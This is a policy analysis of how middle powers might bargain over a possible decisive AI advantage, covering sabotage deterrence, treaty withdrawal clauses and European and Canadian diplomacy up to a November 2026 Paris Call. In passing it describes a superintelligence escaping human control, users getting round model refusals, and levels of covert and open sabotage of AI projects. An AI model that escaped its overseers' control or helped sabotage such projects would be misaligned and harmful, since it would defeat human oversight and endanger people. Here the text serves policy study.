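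These negotiations were about who may use powerful AI and hardly about limiting it. At the G7 lunch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set common standards for testing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". But an ally that has just lost access to a model will first ask to get it back, and a trusted-partner scheme could satisfy it without restricting what any American company builds. Chatham House argues that blocking a model around the time of its release, as the June order did, does nothing to slow the development of the next one, and that keeping out foreign safety institutes leaves fewer people able to check how dangerous the blocked model is.

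## How weaker states could bargain with a country that might gain a decisive lead

The June order deprived allied countries of two American models for a few weeks, but many strategists worry that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other country from then on. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that this is technically possible, but warn that frightened governments could act on the belief anyway, in the worst case by attacking first.

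A government that takes the danger seriously has to decide what to ask of the leading country while that country still needs something from it. China could threaten American data centres and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but most countries can do neither.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as advantages sufficient to enable their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a newer definition, which adds that the leader can keep its position indefinitely. Getting from today's AI to such an advantage takes at least five steps.

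First, someone has to build superintelligence. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. Segal adds that this is "not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical. Still, the assumption has become easier to accept. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect it within a decade.

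Second, the country that gets there first has to pull far ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Seven months is not normally a decisive lead. The usual argument that it could become one is that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that started seven months before its rival would then make almost six years of progress, at the old pace, before the rival began.

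Mateusz objects that nobody knows what such self-improvement requires or where it would stop. Rendall and colleagues also cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, since a rival that steals a model does not have to repeat the research.

Third, the lead has to overcome nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that can wreck a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also neutralise rivals' nuclear forces. AI might give a country a monopoly by locating every submarine and mobile launcher, or by making missile defence work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart these methods even if a superintelligence used them. The leader would also need near-perfect results, because a defence that stopped 99 percent of 300 warheads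 would still let three through.

Fourth, the leading country has to turn military superiority into lasting control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures to impose the political outcome it wanted. AI might make control easier, for instance through automated surveillance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that, past some point, AI would let the leader consolidate its position indefinitely. If that belief is wrong, weaker states could hold out until they caught up.

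Fifth, the leading government has to stay in control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages countries to neglect safety, and that a superintelligence which escaped human control might end up in charge. In that case, no promise from Washington or Beijing would protect weaker states.

These doubts compound. If a government thinks each of the five steps is 70 percent likely, given that the earlier ones have happened, it should put the chance of all five at about 17 percent. Permanent subordination would then be unlikely, but most defence ministries would still plan for a risk of that size.

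Countries without nuclear weapons have reason to worry even if AI never lets the United States defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. The United States could still dictate terms to Canada or Japan if their hospitals, factories and armies ran on American AI. Forethought, a research group, imagines the United States producing 99 percent of the world's output, which would give it enormous influence without using force.

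### Picking a patron or keeping a choice

Weaker states' bargaining power depends partly on how the great powers treat their AI. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, contrasts two possibilities. If Washington and Beijing treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, a middle power must pick a patron, make itself hard to replace and prove that it can guard secrets. If they treat AI more like oil, a middle power mainly needs money to buy it and can play the two suppliers against each other.

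Leicht thinks the hardest situation for weaker states would be a mixture, in which the United States restricts its best models while China sells slightly weaker ones cheaply to everyone. A country that chose the Chinese models could badly regret it if the American ones later became essential to its security.

In its advice on sovereign AI, Chatham House treats alignment with one superpower as a reasonable choice for some countries, especially those with urgent security threats or little technical capacity. These countries commit to the superpower's technology and in return get access, lower costs and perhaps protection. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, offering capital and energy and receiving advanced models and a large data centre project.

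The partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. It may have to adopt foreign standards it dislikes, and the rival bloc may shut it out. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. To limit the damage if the bet goes wrong, it recommends:

- a written agreement that guarantees access and states when either side may suspend it
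- enough engineers at home to evaluate foreign systems and to run alternatives
- using energy, location or market access to win concessions at the moment of alignment

Weaker states can easily neglect the timing of a deal. A country has the most to offer just before it commits, because afterwards the superpower already has the data centres or diplomatic support it wanted.

Chatham House also describes three alternatives to alignment. A country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It can pool money and bargaining power with similar countries. Or it can hedge by combining suppliers from several countries, as Japan does, although this takes a lot of expertise and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

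Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) combines pooling with hedging. It recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others secure enough capacity of their own, and enough portability, that no single supplier can halt their most important systems. Portability means being able to move data and software between suppliers without rebuilding everything. A hospital with portable systems could switch models if it lost access to one, provided it had somewhere else to run them.

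This plan's main leverage is public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services, compared with up to 10 billion euros of public money for the EU's planned large AI computing centres. Brookings wants governments to commit a fixed share of their purchasing in areas such as power grids, telecommunications and defence. Companies could borrow against those contracts, and early customers would give them data to improve their products. The plan concentrates on industrial AI and robotics because American companies are less entrenched there.

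Japan's Noetra project would still leave the country dependent on the United States. It brings together companies such as Sony and Honda to build models for robots and factories, but its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which American export controls could restrict. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips and keeping models with downloadable weights as a fallback.

These measures would help a country survive a supplier's refusal, like the one in June. They would do much less against a country with a decisive advantage, since making hospital software portable, for example, would not stop a cyberweapon. The timetable is also slow. Noetra expects its first major model around fiscal year 2028 and its robotics model around 2030, later than some company leaders expect superintelligence.

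### Access first, then a superintelligence that refuses

Forethought's forecast is much bleaker. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up, so it does not recommend that they build frontier models. They have leverage because the United States may need their help to beat China. They make chips and chipmaking equipment, and they can offer military and diplomatic support.

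In the first stage of its plan, middle powers use this leverage to keep their economic and military weight. They insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces. They host data centres, use American AI widely and invest heavily in the companies that build it, so that cutting them off would also hurt the United States. They also build factories, robots and power supplies, which advanced AI needs to produce physical goods.

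Forethought thinks access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous indefinitely. AI is worth little to a carmaker without factories, suppliers and skilled people, and most of the world's factories and skilled people are outside the United States. If competition among AI companies keeps prices low, much of the profit from using AI could go to the owners of these other resources. The argument is weaker if a superintelligence can build its own factories and robots quickly, because foreign ones would lose their value.

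Middle powers also need a fallback if Washington refuses. Forethought proposes that they threaten to side with China, and ultimately to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Brookings rejects this approach. It notes that the United States depends on foreign lithography machines, memory and materials, but says that treating these supplies as "instruments of pressure" would invite the confrontation middle powers should avoid.

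The dispute is partly about whether the threat is believable. A country that carried it out could lose American military protection as well as American AI, and American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment produced abroad with American technology. In Putnam's terms, a government would also need its own parliament, companies and voters to accept a turn towards Beijing, and Washington may reasonably doubt that they would. But Brookings' restraint also has a drawback, because a supplier that promises never to stop supplying gives up much of its bargaining power.

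Forethought's second stage applies if economic leverage is not enough. Middle powers would first demand that the United States pause or slow its AI development. They would also demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become vastly richer than all other countries, but its AI would not help it overpower them.

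*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why countries can more easily promise to share power before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of having all of it, so the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have this reason to share. Britain is in a worse position than either because it has almost no chance of winning, and so has little to give up in return for a share. It has to offer something else, which is why Forethought emphasizes chips and alliances so heavily.

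Patell and Guest give two reasons to distrust a promise from a future dominant power. First, its incentives would change. Breaking a treaty damages a country's reputation, but reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs anybody's cooperation. Second, its government could change, through an election or because power altered its aims.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions does not work, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Such a government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until it was strong enough to dominate everyone. Patell and Guest see more promise in an escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and recover them only if it kept its word. However, the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and it is hard to think of any that would be.

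Writing respect for sovereignty into a superintelligence's design avoids reliance on anyone's good intentions, at least in principle. Companies already publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think that adding sovereignty to them would send a useful signal even if the United States could later take it out. A real guarantee would be much harder:

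- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users regularly find ways around the refusals.
- Other countries would have to confirm that the United States had no secret model without the restriction.
- The restricted model would have to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor.
- Technology the model invented for peaceful purposes could still help an army that attacked without it.

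The guarantee would bind only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or destroy its data centres. Americans would be giving permanent military power to a machine, which Forethought concedes might seem "insane" to them. Foreign inspectors would have to judge whether people could ever overpower the system, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

In practice, middle powers could start modestly by asking to see the specifications of AI used in the American government and demanding that military AI obey international law. Forethought urges them to start soon, because they lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

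### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have a way to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, namely wrecking its AI project. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. No state would try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect rivals to disable the project before it finished. They describe five levels of action:

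1. Spies gather information about the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage training data, chips or the model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Burying a data centre to protect it could make it take three to five times as long to build, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each level of attack means, keep data centres away from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

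Secret sabotage may be a poor deterrent because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this makes sabotage easier to hide, but a government that blames a failed run on faulty software has not learned that its rival will punish it. To deter anyone, a state has to show that it is ready to attack, which gives the other side time to prepare.

Governments might also be unwilling to go beyond sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless, particularly while officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They say this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate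 of the likelihood of preventive conflict is among the highest, and that of researchers led by Zachary Burdette of RAND is among the lowest.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, suggests that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also expresses considerable uncertainty about whether a sabotage regime is likely or would be stable.

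Most weaker states cannot make this threat. China has the hackers and missiles to do so, but Canada and Japan would almost certainly not bomb their main ally. Forethought suggests that allies could instead negotiate for "kill switches" for American data centres in return for continuing to supply chips. If the United States took the chips and then withdrew access to its AI, its allies could disable the computers. A president would be very unlikely to accept this unless the allies' chips were irreplaceable.

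The threat of sabotage might be most useful as a reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a government that fears attack to accept inspections, which could show that its data centres run only harmless services. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last without any threat of force, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid.

### When fear makes alignment the better bet

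An invented example shows how a middle power might choose between siding with the leader and going its own way. The numbers reflect both the middle power's prosperity and its independence, and higher numbers are better for it.

| What the middle power does | The leader wins decisively | Nobody wins decisively |
|---|---|---|
| Aligns with the leader | 60 | 70 |
| Builds its own AI alone | 10 | 80 |

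If no country gains a decisive advantage, a weaker state does better by building AI alone than by partnering with the leader, because independence is then worth having. If the leader does gain one, it treats a state that partnered with it tolerably and leaves a state that built alone with almost nothing.

Let *p* be the chance of a decisive win. Aligning is worth 60*p* + 70(1 − *p*) on average, or 70 − 10*p*. Building alone is worth 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*), or 80 − 70*p*. The two are equal when 60*p* = 10, so aligning is better once *p* exceeds one in six. The government that gave each of the five steps a 70 percent chance would be just past that point, even though it thought a decisive win unlikely. If *p* is one half, aligning is worth 65 and building alone 45.

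Fear of dominance can produce compliance as well as resistance. A minister who warns that the United States may soon dominate the world gives voters a reason to want independence, but also a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the compliant response the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its sovereignty.

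The middle power could also join others in demanding limits on every country's AI. Success is worth 90, because no country dominates the others and the state keeps its independence. Failure is worth 40, because the leader continues anyway and resents the demand. If *q* is the chance of success, the demand is worth 40 + 50*q*. When the chance of a decisive win is one half, aligning is worth 65, so the demand is the better choice only if *q* is greater than one half.

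That is a high bar for countries that do not build the most advanced models, but it is lower if they distrust the leader. Suppose the middle power sees only an even chance that a leader who wins decisively would treat its partners decently, and expects a payoff of 10 if it does not. Aligning is then worth 35 after a decisive win and 52.5 overall, so the joint demand needs to succeed only a little more than a quarter of the time. By this reasoning, a leader that treats its allies badly makes them more willing to organise against it.

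The chance of success also depends on how many states join. Suppose ten states would have a 60 percent chance of winning limits and five would have a 30 percent chance, making joining worth 70 in the larger group and 55 in the smaller. If aligning with the United States is worth 65, each government should join if it expects nine others to, and align if it expects only four. The United States could therefore break up the group by offering a few members better access to its models, without having to persuade anyone that limits are a bad idea.

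*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that takes effect only once its members have at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so that no country has to confront a superpower alone. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders, refuse to import AI services from them, and impose heavier sanctions as outsiders' research became more dangerous. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

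The population requirement would be hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have about 9 percent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries. Some of those developing countries may care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. According to the proposal, sanctions could fail if a superpower believed total victory was near and worth almost any temporary harm.

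A joint demand is more likely to succeed if the superpowers would themselves prefer limits. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other is holding back too, because racing risks war and loss of control. They contrast this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. If these arguments are right, middle powers could do a lot of good by helping each superpower check that the other is holding back, which requires far less leverage than forcing them to stop.

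### A way out of the treaty

Weaker states could also fear an agreement meant to protect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model and require approval for training runs above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, though others could join later.

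A country that signed the treaty would give up its own route to frontier AI and place a lot of trust in two superpowers. It might later conclude that the danger had passed, that other members were cheating, or that a country outside the treaty was overtaking everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, responds to the last worry by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud computing could detect and deter outsiders. A cautious government would still want to know how to leave the treaty if that failed.

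Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without a withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke argues that states will especially want a way out of AI treaties because their view of the risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a treaty that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken. In Putnam's terms, an exit clause could widen the range of limits a parliament will accept, because legislators know the commitment need not be permanent.

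Arms treaties usually let members leave if "extraordinary events" endanger their supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Exit clauses make a treaty easier to join, but they also make members' promises less reliable.

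Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave the treaty and respond before it was finished. Four months is rather short for a notice period, since about 72 percent of those in a sample of 86 international agreements were at least as long. The expiry date also has a drawback, because companies that expected the limits to end could spend the fifth year preparing to race, and would have a clear date to plan their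 lobbying around.

A short notice period also helps the strongest member more. If the United States withdrew, it could resume training in its existing data centres as soon as the four months were over. A middle power might first have to build one, and the fastest schedule for a one-gigawatt facility, which uses about the output of a large power station, is 12 months. The clause that reassures weak states that they can leave would therefore also give the leader a head start if it left. Requiring longer notice from the countries with the most computing power would reduce this problem, though Washington and Beijing would probably resist it.

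A state that withdrew from the draft treaty could still face an attack if it tried to develop superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal", but Article XII recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

Regularly revising a treaty could make some withdrawals unnecessary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposed treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit on training. A middle power with a vote at that meeting could seek a change without giving up the treaty's protection. Under a council that began with only the United States and China, the middle power would have to persuade one of the countries it feared.

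## Europe, Canada and Britain between dependence on American AI and calls to slow it

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. China, India, France and the European Union signed, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and complained that European rules burdened American companies. He also dismissed fears about jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings", according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The British government thought the declaration did too little. It complained that the text was unclear about how global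 governance would work in practice and avoided the harder questions about national security, according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*. It also said it would sign only what was in Britain's national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters.

The British complaint was fair. Knott notes that the declaration did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, Britain, in 2023. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that people who wanted to present work on security threats in Paris had to hire hotel rooms around the city, and that the opening address invited delegates to dismiss existential risk as science fiction. The hosts were more interested in catching up in AI. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen followed with a €200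 billion fund for European AI.

Observers disagree about Britain's real reason for refusing the declaration. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain was defending the safety agenda it had started at Bletchley. Chatham House says the government had promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment and moving its business rules closer to America's. Because the declaration was weak, Britain could easily have refused it for either reason. Its choice in November 2026, when the text was stronger and the Americans again stayed out, is better evidence of what it wanted.

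### Carney's "third path"

Mark Carney made the case for cooperation among middle powers at Davos in January 2026. They must act together, he said, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". Dyer (2026), in *Mark Carney’s campaign for middle powers*, credits the speech as a whole with making him the middle powers' unofficial leader. On AI, he wanted countries to avoid a forced choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers", according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, most of them American.)

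Carney's argument predates the June order against Anthropic, and the trade war with the United States had already given him most of his reasons by then. When he launched Canada's AI strategy on 4 June, he warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, according to South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026) reports that in Dublin, just after the order, he called for a "third path with impact" for middle powers.

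Carney explained the economics most clearly in an address to the European Parliament on 17 September, which The Walrus published as *Mark Carney* (2026). He argued that Canada and Europe do not need to be self-sufficient, because a powerful country's leverage over a weaker one "collapses well before complete independence is achieved."

An example with invented numbers shows why this could be true. Suppose access to the best American model is worth 100 to Canada and the best alternative is worth 70. By threatening to cut Canada off, the United States can extract concessions worth up to 30. If Canada and Europe improve the alternative to 90, the United States can extract at most 10 with the same threat, even though its model is still better. In Putnam's terms, they now have less to lose from no agreement. The argument is weaker for a model like Mythos, because a second-best model that misses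 the flaw an attacker finds may be worth much less than 70 to a hospital.

The main difficulty is paying for a good alternative. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council that Canada does not want to rely on hyperscalers "south of the border". But Canadian-owned computing is likely to cost more than renting capacity from them.

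Canada has also become less willing to regulate AI at home. Its broad AI bill, which Lametti says was moving towards the European model, died in January 2025. Critics complain that the strategy that replaced it is largely voluntary. In his address to the European Parliament, Carney listed AI, semiconductors, critical minerals and vaccines as things countries need secure access to. That gives Canada a reason to cooperate with Europe but does not commit Canada to limiting anyone's AI.

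Other proposals for middle powers differ on whether to build frontier models. In November 2025, a group including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together, warning that those without it would have to choose between "dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). Liu thinks self-reliance is an illusion even for groups of rich countries, and prefers small coalitions in which each member supplies something the others need (*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, 2026).

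The Netherlands, which published an international AI strategy in July, could bring its hold over chipmaking to such a coalition. But Liu warns that using such leverage may weaken it, citing Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers. The Dutch seem to have sought influence in other ways, and in November they were among the first six governments to sign Macron's declaration.

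### Von der Leyen and the pace of the frontier

The European Commission changed its message on AI over the same period. In 2025 it described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe could get the most value from frontier AI without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift.

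Von der Leyen also supported slowing down. Four days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay urging rival companies to "pace the frontier". He wanted them to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and ask Washington for an antitrust exemption so they could coordinate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea and Mark Zuckerberg opposed it, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Von der Leyen adopted Amodei's phrase and said the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves. If the developers were clear about that, she said, "then we should be too."

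In her speech, she made two promises about frontier AI. The EU would bring the main AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to slow down, though she gave no date and named no companies. It would also work with Canada, Britain and other partners on model testing, verification, early warning and security.

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing a company's rhetoric copied "almost wholesale". There is reason to share her concern, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies might suit them well, particularly if it came with permission to coordinate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute praised von der Leyen's directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines. It had also not said what it would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. The Commission could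 have threatened to use its existing legal powers over the companies that sell these models in Europe.

Slowing frontier AI development would do little harm to European industry. No European company builds the strongest models, so American and Chinese companies would be the ones that had to wait, and European ones would gain time to catch up. European hospitals and factories might get better tools later, but many have barely begun to use those that exist. Politicians can support a limit much more easily when most of the companies it restricts are foreign.

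Von der Leyen was still careful about Washington. In Munich in February she had complained that Europe was being challenged on "everything from territories to tariffs or tech" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Munich Security Conference 2026*). In September she did not once mention the United States by name (Keating 2026, *State of the Union*).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some in Paris and others by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It goes much further than the 2025 declaration. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to:

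- establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control
- publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format
- follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation
- share information about dangerous incidents and give early warning of them

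Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful, because most discussion of AI regulation concerns models on sale, but a dangerous model could escape control before release. However, the Call does not specify when a company must shut a model down. Companies have to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On reporting incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

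*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call has no means of enforcement. The Call's text supports that judgement, since it sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk and does not require anyone to slow down. The promise to follow national standards does least to constrain OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies for which it matters most, because they answer mainly to the United States, where Congress has not passed binding national standards and the government did not sign the Call.

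*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the first list of signatories, which included six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and names nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that was on the first list. Google and Meta did not sign.

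| Government | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Signed | Signed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Britain | Declined | Signed, though missing from the first list |
| Japan | Signed | Signed, though missing from the first list |
| European Union | Signed | Not on either list |
| India | Signed | Not on either list |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
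| United States | Declined | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |

China had been willing to sign a vague declaration but did not sign the Call, which covers testing models and sharing warnings. Britain, which had not signed the declaration, signed the Call even though the United States did not. This makes Britain's 2025 explanation more believable, because the Call deals with the national security questions that Britain had said were missing. Signing without the United States may not have taken much courage, since Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the discussion and the Call asks nothing of the American government.

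Only three of the EU's 27 members signed. Germany did not, even though Canada's AI minister had shown off a Canadian–German AI alliance in September (Hogg 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). German voters and companies seem to have had little reason to object to such a mild text, and one German AI company, Black Forest Labs, signed it. Some governments may have been waiting for a common EU position.

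### Workers, voters and companies

Von der Leyen raised jobs as well as safety in her speech to the European Parliament. She said the "dizzying speed of change and technology" was affecting people's jobs and livelihoods, and also that unemployment was at near-record lows (*State of the Union 2026 Address*). As in the United States, politicians are responding to the fear of job losses before the losses appear in overall unemployment figures.

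The European Commission is responding to that fear with domestic policy. Its *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of initiatives from the speech, promises a Quality Jobs Act by the end of the year to develop skills and give workers "a fair chance". The Act is in the chapter on fairness, while the chapter on AI covers the meeting with the companies, the work with partner countries, and plans for industrial AI, but not employment.

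Trade unions have mostly asked for domestic measures too. The European Trade Union Confederation wants an EU law on algorithmic management, in which software hires, schedules or monitors workers. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft bill in 2024 that would make employers consult staff before using AI for important decisions about them. Parliaments can meet these demands without Chinese or American agreement. A union that feared mass unemployment from AI would have more reason to want an international slowdown, since no European law can stop an American company from building a system that does office work. But the September demand for a slowdown came from the companies' own chief executives, and the Paris Call does not mention jobs.

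Distrust of American technology companies is better documented among leaders than among voters. Carney told the European Parliament that technology platforms want to dictate the rules and to "steal our children's childhoods", and that supposedly global companies turn out to be national when it matters. Von der Leyen proposed keeping children under 13 off social media, under a law also expected to cover AI chatbots. Both leaders evidently think voters want protection from these companies. But the most specific proposal concerns children's use of social media, and a voter who supports it may have no opinion about whether OpenAI should train its next model more slowly.

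In France, the June order made dependence on American AI an issue in the presidential campaign, which gives Macron a reason to be seen leading. The Paris Call let him do so without giving up access to American models or slowing down Mistral. A summit declaration in his name is politically attractive to him whether or not it restrains anyone.

Companies have more money for lobbying than unions do, and more regular access to officials. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Some of that money is American, so US pressure also reaches the EU through the EU's own domestic politics. According to Chatham House, the French and German governments themselves lobbied successfully to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. They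 argued that strict rules would damage European competitiveness.

### The postponed rules

Industry's biggest recent success was a delay to parts of the AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and on AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices. The duties for the first group were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, days before the deadline, and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

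The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had openly asked for this in July 2025, when they called for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the amendment that November. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate. He found it ironic that von der Leyen then praised guardrails.

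The Commission had another explanation for the postponement, that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. This was true and would have justified some delay even without lobbying. Chatham House also lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and worries about growth among the reasons for Europe's retreat from safety rules. All of these factors favoured delay at about the same time, so the postponement cannot show how much each contributed. It does show that the demand to catch up was strong enough to change an existing law. Public fear of AI has not yet had a comparable effect on European diplomacy.

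Workers lost some protection as a result, because the high-risk uses include hiring and managing staff. Safeguards that unions wanted came 16 months late, in the same year that von der Leyen promised workers a fair chance.

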